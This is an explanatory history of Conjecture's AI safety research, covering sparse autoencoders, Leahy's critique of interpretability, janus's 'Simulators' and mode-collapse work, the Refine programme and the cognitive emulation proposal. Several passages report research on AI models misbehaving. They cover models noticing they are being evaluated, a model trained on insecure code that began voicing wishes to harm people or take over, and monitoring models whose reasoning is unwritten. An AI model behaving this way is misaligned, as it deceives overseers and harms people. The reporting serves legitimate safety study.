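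Conjecture did not release its code. In June 2023, outside researchers repeated the artificial-data experiment in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, using code they wrote and published themselves. By then, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had left the company.

### From Conjecture to the large laboratories

The method spread quickly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024), which grew out of a project Sharkey supervised, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionary features were, by automated scores, easier to interpret on average than single neurons or directions from older methods. They could also use the dictionary features to locate more precisely the features a model needs for a particular task. Anthropic published its own large study in October 2023, training autoencoders with dictionaries of up to about 131,000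 features on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

Conjecture deserves only part of the credit for this. An Anthropic researcher had replied to the December 2022 post that Anthropic was already working on something very similar, and the underlying mathematics was decades old. Sharkey estimated that the post added between 0.1 and 4 months of progress, which seems about right. Sharkey also thought the episode partly vindicated Conjecture's habit of publishing quick, rough results, which critics had attacked.

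By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling sparse autoencoders one of its two main goals. OpenAI trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4. The runs in OpenAI's scaling experiments used a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train GPT-4, so Conjecture's fear that the method would need too much of it looks exaggerated. However, the autoencoders' reconstructions of GPT-4's activations were far from perfect.

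Researchers also improved the loss. The L1 penalty is meant only to select entries, but it also shrinks them. If the right value of an entry is 2 and α is 1, the loss (2 − c)² + c is smallest at c = 1.5, so the autoencoder systematically underestimates the value. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this bias by separating the choice of which entries are active from the estimate of how strong they are.

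### Doubts in 2025 and 2026

Even as dictionaries improved, it remained unclear whether their features were useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the features on a practical task, recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They compared dictionary features with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. They trained both on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, including unfamiliar tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

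The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single dictionary feature failed to fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could fit them, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to pause fundamental work on sparse autoencoders and suspected that the field had put too much effort into them. It still found them helpful for exploration, such as when they revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

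Even this advantage may be small. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could detect accidental patterns and poor data about as well as sparse autoencoders. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, promising results kept disappearing when the researchers looked harder for a strong method to compare against.

Other findings cast doubt on the method's basic assumptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports broadly similar quality scores for trained networks and for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A good score therefore doesn't prove that a dictionary has captured something the model learned. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents evidence that language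 models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can describe. Sharkey, who had moved to Apollo Research, another London AI safety organisation, already thought that the features were probably too fine-grained and didn't show how they interact. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses such faults at length, and its co-authors came from many of the organisations that had adopted the method.

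In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would choose measurable tasks related to safety and try the simplest method first. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model realises it is being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complicated methods.

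Sparse autoencoders remain one tool among several. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), researchers called them valuable for studying worrying behaviour, such as a model noticing that it is being evaluated, but said that a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar. To address this, they averaged the activations over a whole turn of the conversation. An AI judge preferred the resulting description 77 percent of the time. However, the judge picked the right turn from ten candidates only 74 percent of the time with this method, compared with 95 percent with the ordinary one.

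Some researchers have returned to Conjecture's starting points. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) is a benchmark of artificial data with known features, meant to show exactly where an autoencoder fails. Others study networks trained to have very few connections, as in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*. This approach is close to Conjecture's suggestion of building models to be easier to understand.

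### Leahy's case against relying on interpretability

Leahy had come to doubt mechanistic interpretability by March 2023, when he gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He posted a summary that August. *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023) argued that such research faces serious barriers to making AGI safe, and that by default it "will likely be net dangerous". This was a big change for Leahy, whose company had made interpretability a main part of its research plan a year earlier, and who had co-authored the polytope paper.

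One of his arguments, a technical one, was that an AGI would act in the world, learn as it went along and do much of its thinking outside its own network, for example in notes, in programs it writes or through other systems. Even a complete account of the network would therefore not be enough to predict what the AGI would do. You'd also need a model of its surroundings and of how it learns from them.

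Leahy also had a political concern. He expected most interpretability research to make AI more capable rather than easier to oversee. A company that understands its model better can use that knowledge to improve the model or to restrain it, but usually only improving it brings in money, so he thought existing institutions had little reason to choose restraint. Conjecture adopted its infohazard policy out of a similar worry about discoveries that make training cheaper. Leahy praised the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as brilliant but extremely early science. He thought that, for the moment, it did more to make companies like Anthropic look safe than to reduce the risk of extinction.

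Readers of *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* mostly discussed the technical argument. One thought an AGI would keep its thinking inside the network, because moving data in and out is slow and improving itself would be more efficient. Leahy strongly disagreed, but accepted that the argument depended on this point and that he might be wrong. AI agents that write and run programs and call on other systems have since become common, which supports his view. Another reader objected that a language model's environment is just text, and was told that the argument was about more general systems. The researcher Stephen Casper wrote that he had come to similar conclusions. A sympathetic reader suggested reducing the risk of advancing AI capabilities by sharing results only within a screened network of safety researchers, but admitted that members might later take jobs with companies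 in the AI race.

*The limited upside of interpretability* makes a stronger version of the technical argument, claiming that the only efficient way to find out what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there. Someone with a background in neuroscience replied that brains are also complex, yet knowledge of them has grown a great deal in twenty years. Interpretability could also be worth trying even if it can't predict everything a model will do, because a tool that catches a model lying would still help.

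Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has given the most developed answer of this kind. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability research is probably dead, and sees no way to understand reliably and in depth what an AI is thinking. But he told 80,000 Hours that simple probes work, and that interpretability can be one of several safeguards that together give people more confidence in a system.

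By late 2026 Anthropic had a more urgent reason to continue its interpretability research. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may stop being a reliable way to catch bad behaviour. The team had therefore shifted from trying to explain whole networks to monitoring models and investigating incidents, including real cyberattacks by AI systems. This is a good answer to the claim that interpretability can't help with safety until it explains everything.

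It answers Leahy's political argument less well. His post gives no example of an interpretability result that made a model more capable, so his claim that the research is dangerous on net remains a prediction about incentives. But those incentives still exist. Anthropic's researchers study Anthropic's own models, and when they find a problem, the company that wants to sell the model also decides what to do about it.

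## Language-model behaviour, the Refine programme and the first retrospective, 2022

Conjecture's interpretability team examined the insides of neural networks, while other researchers there studied language models through the text they produced. Adam Shimi worked on how to do alignment research and on finding new alignment researchers. In November 2022 the company's leaders reviewed all of this work and concluded that most of it had not made meaningful progress on alignment.

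### "Simulators"

Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), a long essay by a researcher who writes under the name janus, argued that GPT is not an agent, a genie or an oracle. The blogger Scott Alexander explained these three types in *Janus Simulators*, his summary for general readers: an agent pursues a goal on its own, a genie carries out orders, and an oracle answers questions. Before GPT-3, people who wrote about advanced AI mostly imagined systems like these, each with a fixed job.

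The argument starts from how GPT produces text. After training, a program can use the network to calculate the probabilities of the next token, pick a token at random according to those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat the process any number of times. The network works like a law of physics that moves the text forward one step at a time. janus called the network the simulator, and the characters and events in the text simulacra.

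Suppose a prompt opens a story in which a chess grandmaster gives a lesson to a seven-year-old. To continue it plausibly, the model has to write strong moves for the grandmaster and blunders for the child. If the story then follows the child home, the same network keeps writing it without the grandmaster. It would be odd to attribute to the network either the grandmaster's aim of teaching or the child's aim of winning. janus compared this to two people taking the same exam. Both obey the laws of physics, but if one fails, we attribute the failure to that person rather than to physics.

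The training rule, called log loss, explains why blunders and mistakes are part of the job. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its penalty is −ln p. Say that a certain question in the training data is followed by "yes" 80 percent of the time and by "no" 20 percent. A model that gives "yes" probability p then has an average penalty of

−0.8·ln p − 0.2·ln(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.93 at p = 0.99. Training therefore pushes the model towards the real frequencies, whether or not "yes" is true. A good text predictor should give the wrong answer as often as people do, unlike an oracle, which should always give the right one.

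janus drew several predictions from this. A text predictor should be able to simulate characters with any aims, and with any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability, so a more accurate model need not be a more purposeful one. It should also lack some of the motives that alignment theorists feared. An agent that cared about predicting well would have reason to make its text easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being shut down. But GPT writes nothing during this training. It predicts fixed documents, and its output never changes what it sees next, so training can't reward it for influencing anything. A simulated character could still scheme, and janus thought that most of a model's potential for good or harm lay in its characters.

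The view also implies that a test measures only how one prompt performs. Researchers had already raised accuracy on some benchmarks by up to 30 percent just by changing the order of the examples in the prompt. A company that sees its model fail with one prompt may badly underestimate what the model can do.

janus admitted some large gaps. A page of text omits most of what led its author to write it, and the argument assumes that training really does produce a network that only predicts. The essay also describes a model fresh from training on text. Companies then train it further to be a helpful assistant, and janus left open what that does to a simulator.

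### Disputes and later versions

Critics drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. If a web page gives the product of two large primes and then the primes, its author could start with the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. One reviewer on LessWrong thought this undermined the essay's main thesis, because GPT solves many problems in ways that don't look like simulating whoever wrote the text.

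Defenders answered that only the text moves forward in steps, and that janus had made no claim about what happens inside the network. The reviewer then asked what the idea predicts. On that reading, almost anything that runs in steps is a simulator, including AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go. A defender replied that you can't give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue like Carlsen. That seems to me to describe correctly what is special about GPT, but it makes the thesis much more modest.

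One of the defenders said that the word "simulator" is no more accurate than "next-token predictor", but that it combines several ideas in one term and makes them easier to think with. janus later agreed that the essay mostly said obvious things.

Other writers developed the idea. *Role play with large language models*, a 2023 paper in *Nature*, presented much the same view to an academic audience. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* restated the idea in terms of predictive processing, a theory that the brain works by predicting its own input.

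The most thorough test so far is Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which credits janus among several others and takes up the question the essay left open. It proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the model also learns from each training example what sort of character would give that answer.

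This explains some strange results. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, its output also began to include wishes to harm people or take over the world. The wider change did not appear when they trained a model on the same code but had the user ask for it to be insecure, presumably because obeying a request isn't a sign of malice. Researchers also found an internal feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls such bad behaviour and is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

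Marks and colleagues were unsure how complete the account is. The Assistant might be the only thing in the system with aims, or the underlying network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them. They also attributed bizarre errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word, to the network simulating its character badly. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute. There is good evidence that the network simulates characters, but much weaker evidence that nothing else in the system has aims.

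### "Mysteries of mode collapse"

Two months after the essay, janus published observations of a model that no longer behaved like a simulator. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared davinci, an original GPT-3 model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In mode collapse, a model's output narrows drastically towards a few answers.

davinci gave varied replies to the question "Are bugs real?" text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer and that individuals must decide for themselves, often with more than 99 percent probability on each token. janus also asked both models for a random number between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more on 97 than on other numbers. Other wordings changed which number was most likely, but that number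 usually got between 10 and 70 percent of the probability. Even when the prompt described a fair die, the model was biased towards the highest number. Only one prompt, which imitated a Python programming session, gave a fairly even spread.

Raising the temperature did not restore sensible variety, which suggests that the model had not merely become more cautious in its choices. This setting, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one token has 99 percent, one sensible alternative has 0.9 percent, and a thousand nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent. At T = 1.9, the top token falls to 56 percent, but the sensible alternative rises only to about 5 percent, while the nonsense rises to 39 percent. In practice, janus found that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference and 1.9 soon produced word salad.

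janus then edited the answer about bugs partway through and let the model continue. After one edit, which had some people believing in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance", the model still finished with exactly the same sentence as before. janus called such endings attractors, and found none in davinci. Only after several attempts did an edit produce a different conclusion. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, supplied an extreme case. Researchers there had trained a model too hard to write positive text, and its stories all ended in wedding parties. Once, unable to get there smoothly, it inserted a section break and started a new story.

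This looked to janus more like an agent steering towards a goal than like a simulator. A commenter gave a more mundane explanation, which was that a good assistant should answer "probably" every time when it rates a claim 80 percent likely, rather than "yes" four times out of five. That explains some of the lost variety, but not biased die rolls.

### The correction

The post's original title gave reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the cause. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to write answers that the second rates highly. But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus corrected the mistake and apologised for spreading it. Nobody had challenged it in months of conversations with dozens of people.

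OpenAI then disclosed that it had actually trained the model to copy answers written by people, along with model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. RLHF could still have been an indirect cause, because the model answers came from earlier models whose training OpenAI did not fully describe.

In spring 2023 another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, did not favour 97. Over four prompts, the researchers found no consistent difference in entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability, between the base model, davinci, and the two trained ones. They also re-examined one of janus's stranger examples, a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, in which the narrator kept walking out. The narrator also walked out in six of davinci's ten attempts, though these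 were run at a low temperature, which reduces variety anyway. The researchers suggested that RLHF may even protect variety, since it usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model.

A commenter who had generated a lot of poetry was not persuaded, saying that text-davinci-003 kept producing cheerful rhymes even when told not to rhyme, while text-davinci-002 was much more flexible. The commenter pointed out that per-token entropy can miss this entirely, since a model may have many ways to word every sentence and still end each story at a wedding. The researchers had also tried to measure similarity of meaning, but gave up because their measure rated similar texts as very different.

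janus was right about the narrowing and wrong about how OpenAI had produced it in this model. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later overview, treats the loss of variety as a common side effect of both RLHF and instruction training. Other researchers have since disturbed an aligned model's text on purpose and watched it return to its usual answer, much as janus did.

### Shimi's methods research and Refine

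Shimi led Conjecture's epistemology team, which studied how people could make progress on a problem as unfamiliar as alignment. In posts such as *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, he argued that researchers should expect the problem to be hard. He expected progress to come from many different ways of stating the problem, rather than from one direct attack that solved it. Each formulation might reveal a little evidence, and someone could perhaps combine it all at the end.

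That requires researchers who think differently from one another, and the field had few. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment*, Shimi blamed this partly on false beliefs about entry requirements. Newcomers thought they had to master mathematics and philosophy or have a background in machine learning, though much good work used only the basics. They also got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from asking other researchers, and they didn't know any.

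His remedy was Refine, a three-month, fully paid programme in London for people who wanted to develop their own ideas about alignment and find funding for them. The first cohort, in 2022, had five participants. The posts under LessWrong's *Refine* tag include Paul Bricman's *Benchmarking Proposals on Risk Scenarios* and another participant's proposal to treat AI safety as a technical engineering safety problem.

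Shimi reviewed the programme on 24 November in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He had wanted each participant to leave with a research agenda radically different from existing ones, and by that standard he scored the programme 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, though these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one needed more training first. But the participants had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

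He blamed his own choices for the result. He had advertised on websites and chat servers that already attracted similar people, so he had no real chance of recruiting a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants had most of the traits needed for independent research, but each lacked at least one. He also thought he should have begun with an overview of existing work and exercises in finding its faults.

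Shimi decided against a second cohort. SERI MATS, a larger training programme, was already doing well at producing new researchers. He had also come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what to do about alignment, to the next generation. He thought his own team could work on that question directly.

The score of zero is only weak evidence against the programme. If each participant had a 20 percent chance of producing a radically new agenda, a remarkable rate for a three-month course, a cohort of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Shimi was also judging them only weeks after they finished. His reasons for stopping depended more on what else he could do with his time, and they are more convincing than the score.

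### The retrospective of November 2022

The day before Shimi's review, Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell published Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). This was an interim review, written while the company was still hiring for at least nine roles, whereas Leahy wrote his March 2026 retrospective as the project was ending. The four judged each piece of work by whether it had made a catastrophe less likely, and they judged nearly all of it harshly.

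| Work | What they thought it had achieved | What they thought was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Computing infrastructure | Software comparable to that of many large industry laboratories | It only helps people do alignment research |
| Polytope research | A new view of how networks represent things | Negligible practical use so far, and too much time spent on polish |
| "Simulators" | A popular essay that probably sharpened readers' intuitions | Experienced researchers did not find it helpful, and it took months |
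| Methods research | A clearer strategy for Conjecture | It mostly pointed at the hard problem without making headway |
| Refine | Participants who understood the field better | Radically different research agendas |
| Support for SERI MATS in London and ARENA, another training programme | Growing interest in alignment in London | More researchers help only indirectly |

They also regretted how they had raised money. Senior staff had spent far longer than expected seeking money from the field's usual donors, and for a few months the company had shaped its research to be easy for funders to understand, which slowed it down.

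Conjecture planned to work in much shorter cycles as well as publish faster. It said its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six. The founders still believed in trying many approaches at once, as they had promised in April, but they no longer thought they had the money to do so and would concentrate on one agenda. They wished they had started developing products and seeking venture capital earlier, and were setting up a separate brand, Lemma Labs, to sell software. They had also been dismissive of attempts to get AI developers to cooperate, but they had found other alignment laboratories more willing than expected and now planned to work on this directly.

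The sparse autoencoder post, published the following month, became Conjecture's most influential interpretability result, which supports the decision to work faster. The verdict on "Simulators" now looks too harsh, because Anthropic's researchers were still building on the idea in 2026. But neither piece solved alignment, which was the standard the founders had set themselves.

Readers on the Alignment Forum liked the candour but questioned the new plans. Ben Pace thought the work was much better than he had expected, but warned that selling products could make the company lose its focus on alignment, since he guessed it might take three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable. He also thought Conjecture had been too eager to make everyone feel comfortable, and that cooperation wasn't worth having if it meant not telling people they might be endangering civilisation.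 Neel Nanda disagreed, arguing that such frankness can end cooperation that would have benefited everyone. Leahy's later campaigning was much closer to the frankness Pace wanted.

The researcher Alex Flint wrote that progress on alignment had usually come from thinking about the problem for a long time, and asked how Conjecture chose what to do in a two-week sprint. Nobody answered him in the thread. The company was then drafting an agenda to tie together interpretability, the study of language models, methods research and research tools. In 2023 it announced an agenda called cognitive emulation, a proposal to build AI in a different way.

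## The cognitive emulation proposal of 2023

On 25 February 2023 Conjecture announced its new main research direction, cognitive emulation (CoEm), a way of designing AI so that people could know in advance what it would be unable to do. Conjecture's post introducing it, *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), is subtitled "A Naive AI Safety Proposal" and is only a few pages long. It lists the properties such a system should have but gives hardly any detail about how to build one. Leahy gave some of the missing detail in podcast interviews that spring and summer.

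### A bounded system instead of an aligned one

Leahy told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), that he did not know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start. Conjecture therefore chose what it considered a far simpler goal, "predictably boundable" systems. A system is bounded if you can say in advance what it won't be able to do. As a trivial example, anyone who understands a pocket calculator's circuits knows that it can't send an email. A system's goals matter much less if you know it can't do anything catastrophic.

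Nobody can give that sort of assurance about a large language model. Scaling laws don't predict which abilities a larger model will gain, and people were still finding new uses for GPT-3 long after its release. A company that keeps training bigger models could therefore build a dangerous one without noticing.

Conjecture wanted its systems to have human limits. It hoped to build systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", and that would fail as people do when something went wrong. Societies have long experience of what people can and can't do, and their laws are implicitly based on it. Fraud law, for example, rests on the assumption that a swindler can talk to only so many victims a day. Conjecture did not think people were inherently safe, or that human thinking would stay sane through 100,000 years of self-improvement. It proposed testing its designs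 by whether CoEms could replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves.

The word "emulation" is slightly misleading, because Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning, not copy the brain. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out those steps, provided that nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. The company compared this to the programming language Rust, which by default prevents certain dangerous uses of memory. A programmer who needs to get around the protection has to mark that code "unsafe", so everyone knows where to look for problems.

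Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works although nobody understands why, the equivalent of unsafe code in an AI system. Most of modern machine learning is Magic, and so is a lot of human intuition. Companies usually make a model more capable by using more computing power to train a network they can't understand, which adds more Magic. Conjecture accepted that it would need some Magic too, but planned to use as little as possible and to record where it was and why.

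The systems also had to be useful for many purposes. Conjecture pointed out that people can put enormous effort into almost any aim, as speedrunners do when they compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. It expected this flexibility to come fairly naturally with human-like reasoning, and thought engineers could mostly leave out emotions, desires and the wish to survive. The resulting systems would be roughly corrigible, meaning that people could correct them and give them new tasks without resistance.

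Conjecture planned to use these bounded systems to speed up research that people might not finish in time, above all a more formal theory of how to align a superintelligence. Building CoEms would not solve alignment, and Conjecture expected people to supervise them. If the plan worked, the world could get through the period in which any careless company might cause a catastrophe, and do so before anyone built the first AGI.

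### What Leahy added in interviews

Leahy illustrated the difference to Greenberg with the example of someone who can't program asking GPT-4 for a program. They can't tell whether the code does what they asked. They can ask GPT-4 to explain it, but if they delete the explanation and ask again, they may get a quite different one that sounds just as good. Either explanation may have nothing to do with how the network produced the code.

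A finished CoEm would return the program with a trace, a record of the decisions that led to it and the evidence for each. The user could ask for the reason behind any decision, then for the reason behind that, until they reached a fact or a logical step they could check. Leahy emphasised that he was describing systems and not models. Neural networks would be some of the parts in a larger piece of software, and the trace would come from how the parts fitted together.

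Leahy thought this was possible because human science already works that way. No single person understands a whole computer, but engineers have the processor's blueprint, textbooks explain the physics of transistors, and people can read the operating system's source code. Tens of thousands of people had to cooperate to make the machine, so each had to describe their part in words or drawings that others could follow. Leahy contrasted this with an imaginary species whose children inherit all their parents' memories. Such a species might make scientific leaps that nobody could teach to a human, and he expected neural networks to learn to reason in a similarly alien way unless people built them not to.

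Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they can't explain, and only afterwards work out a case that others can check. Leahy largely agreed. He thought reproducing intuition cleanly might take 50 years of research, but that language models already supplied most of the intuition a CoEm would need. A CoEm could use them as small opaque parts, as long as those parts communicated through something as narrow as language. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once and have to write down any long sum, so in his view a great deal of human thinking takes place in notes, tools and institutions rather than in brains.

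Leahy used almost the same observation against interpretability. With CoEm it gave him hope, because engineers can arrange the thinking outside the network so that people can read it. But the computer example shows only that somebody can follow each link in a long chain of explanations. He also needed to show that people could realistically check the whole chain, which he admitted would take a massive amount of work.

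Leahy also acknowledged that a CoEm's safety could fail. It would have no personality or aims of its own, so a person would have to supply them. He said that an aligned system asked to shoot its user in the foot would refuse and bring flowers, while a CoEm would take off the whole leg. If a user put a CoEm in a loop that let it set its own next steps, and told it to build nanotechnology, he said, it would no longer be bounded and the user would probably die. He said in *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation*, an April 2023 podcast from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, that he expected it to be easy to make a CoEm superhuman just by "changing variables".

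These admissions mean that a CoEm is "bounded" only in the hands of a careful user. If a user can remove the limit by changing a setting, nobody can say beforehand what the system will be unable to do. Conjecture partly acknowledged this in a footnote, which changed the claim that CoEms "limit" dangerous abilities to say that they allow the user to limit them. Leahy concluded that a laboratory with such a system should guard it as closely as a state guards its secrets and publish nothing about how it worked.

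### One task in twenty steps

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether switching to a cheaper supplier of medicines would save money. A manager could give a large model a year of invoices and both suppliers' price lists, and ask for the answer in a single call. The model replies that the hospital would save £212,000. If it has mistaken a box of 30 tablets for a box of 100, the manager can't tell from the number, which looks plausible.

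A cognitive emulation system might split the job into 20 steps. A small language model copies the name, quantity and price of each medicine from the invoices, and ordinary code checks that the copied lines add up to the printed totals. Another model finds a likely match among the new supplier's products, and a pharmacist confirms that the two are equivalent. Code then converts the pack sizes, adds delivery charges and subtracts one bill from the other. If the result looks odd, the manager can trace it back to the line that caused it.

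Say that each step is right 99 percent of the time and that errors are independent. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

So splitting a task can make the answer worse. A single call that is right 90 percent of the time would beat these 20 steps. The benefit comes from the checks that splitting makes possible. If they catch nine errors in ten and the system corrects those, each step fails only 0.1 percent of the time, and the chance of a correct result becomes

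0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98

In practice, errors are often not independent, especially if the same model does the work and checks it. The model may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it.

This illustration concerns reliability, which does not limit what a system can do. The arithmetic would be the same if the 20 steps produced a nerve agent. Checking can even make a system more capable by letting it complete longer tasks. At 99 percent reliability per step, a system has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9 percent, about 693.

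A bound has to come from other restrictions, such as giving the hospital's system no internet connection, limiting its models' output to product names and numbers, and requiring a person to place any order. Engineers can state such limits before they switch the system on, and test them. This is fairly easy for a program that compares prices. Conjecture needed equally clear limits for a system general enough to do alignment research. Those are much harder to set, because research consists largely of doing things that nobody specified in advance.

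### Related ideas

Conjecture did not claim to have invented the components of cognitive emulation, and named Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought among those with similar ideas. In process supervision, developers reward a model for each good step of reasoning instead of only for a correct final answer. This also focuses on the steps, but it is a way of training a network, which may remain one large black box afterwards. The most similar idea is factored cognition, which Ought studied. It splits a hard question into small ones that people or models can answer separately. Cognitive emulation also requires the whole system to stay within the human range of ability.

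Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a particular brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls such copies "ems". Conjecture acknowledged Hanson's earlier claim to the word "emulation", but said its own use was closer to the usual meaning in computer science. People who consider ems safe reason that a copy of a decent person should also be decent, but the copy would be as hard to understand as any brain. Conjecture wanted a system that people could trust because they understood it.

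### Too little detail to judge

Readers of Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong mostly wanted to know what the company was going to do. One commenter called the proposal a list of things one would like from a safe AI, not a research agenda, because it lacked a "how". Others asked for a single concrete research path. One sympathetic reader guessed that Conjecture would take language models apart with interpretability tools until less and less of them was Magic. Later descriptions of the plan suggest that this guess was wrong, but readers could not have ruled it out from the post.

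On 9 March, three readers who had spent a few hours on the proposal published *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*. They asked what the building blocks were, what would count as an experiment, how Conjecture would reduce Magic, and how many of its researchers would work on it. A commenter thanked them and promised a follow-up post in the next couple of weeks. Someone later asked whether it was still coming and got no answer in the thread. Another reader posted further questions in April.

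In July the company published a fuller description, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), which at least showed what kind of engineering it had in mind. It would build libraries of small "AI macros", each of which did one human-level task, and use language models sparingly and for specific jobs. It would avoid four things it associated with other laboratories:

- ever larger general models at the centre of the system
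- autonomous agents, or swarms of them
- big black boxes where more specific parts would do
- training a system from end to end to act in the world, which leaves its aims to a process nobody understands

Conjecture thought cognitive emulation would replace the risk that an AI pursues the wrong aims with the more familiar risk that a person misuses it. But the introduction did not explain how to calculate or prove a limit on what the assembled system could do, which was the critics' main question.

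In the February post, Conjecture said it would withhold technical details, in line with its infohazard policy, because other companies were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. One reader couldn't see why a company would hide a method for controlling AI. Leahy told Clearer Thinking that removing the safety measures would often make such a system stronger, so instructions for building it would also help people build something worse. That is a coherent reason for secrecy, but it also means that the design's safety depends heavily on who has it, so outsiders can't verify its safety from a description of its merits.

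### Understanding a system and bounding it

*Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, published in March, also expressed doubt that understanding a system is enough to bound its capabilities. It gave the example of neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain. They could say what the child was able to do now, but not necessarily what the same brain would be able to do at thirty. An AI system that learns, or that people keep giving new tools, raises the same problem.

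One of the three, Charlotte, made the argument more general. People and advanced AI systems can both, in principle, carry out any computation given enough time and memory, so what matters is whether a system can do a task in a reasonable time with few enough errors, rather than whether it has the ability at all. Charlotte thought it would be about as hard to predict how error rates fall with experience in a system people understand as in one they don't. The hospital example supports this concern, since a tenfold drop in errors there makes tasks ten times as long feasible without adding any new ability.

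The objection is strongest against a system that can learn freely. Engineers can keep a system's abilities roughly constant by leaving its parts unchanged, resetting its memory after each job and withholding tools. But each restriction also makes the system less useful for open-ended research.

Conjecture's confidence in human-level systems also met with scepticism. The researcher Wei Dai quoted the claim that people have a lot of experience in building beneficial and safe systems out of humans, and replied that the AI race was evidence of the opposite. He added that people did not even know how to set up a corporation whose leaders wouldn't gamble with everyone's future. Another reader answered that food companies don't routinely and knowingly sell poison and that medicine does more good than harm, both improvements on Victorian times. This is a fair defence of gradual progress, but food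 regulators had generations to learn from their mistakes, and Conjecture expected AGI much sooner.

The claim that human-like systems would be easy to redirect also puzzled the three questioners. Paying a neighbour to do something changes their incentives, but not what they ultimately want. If "retargetable" meant a change in ultimate aims, people are a poor model for it. Leahy's account in June suggests that he meant something weaker, a tool with no aims of its own that works on whatever its user chooses. That avoids the problem of changing a system's aims, but it requires engineers to separate human reasoning from human motives, and Conjecture gave no evidence that they could.

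### Human text and human reasoning

Conjecture meant to use language models for the parts of thinking that nobody can write down as rules. These models learn from text that people wrote, but the company's July introduction described the logic of large language models as entirely different from human thought. It is therefore fair to ask how a system that contains them could reason like a human.

A network can learn to produce sentences that look like steps of human reasoning without having reached its answer through those steps. Similarly, a pupil who copies a neighbour's multiplication homework may hand in the same answers as one who knows the table, but won't be able to do the next page without help.

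Leahy replied, in effect, that the models don't need to think like people internally if their jobs are small enough. In the hospital example, it hardly matters how a network recognises the name of a medicine, because code and a pharmacist check the result. This works well when answers are easy to check, but less well when a component has to judge which of five research ideas is most promising. The judgement is the valuable part of that job, and the trace would record only which idea the model picked.

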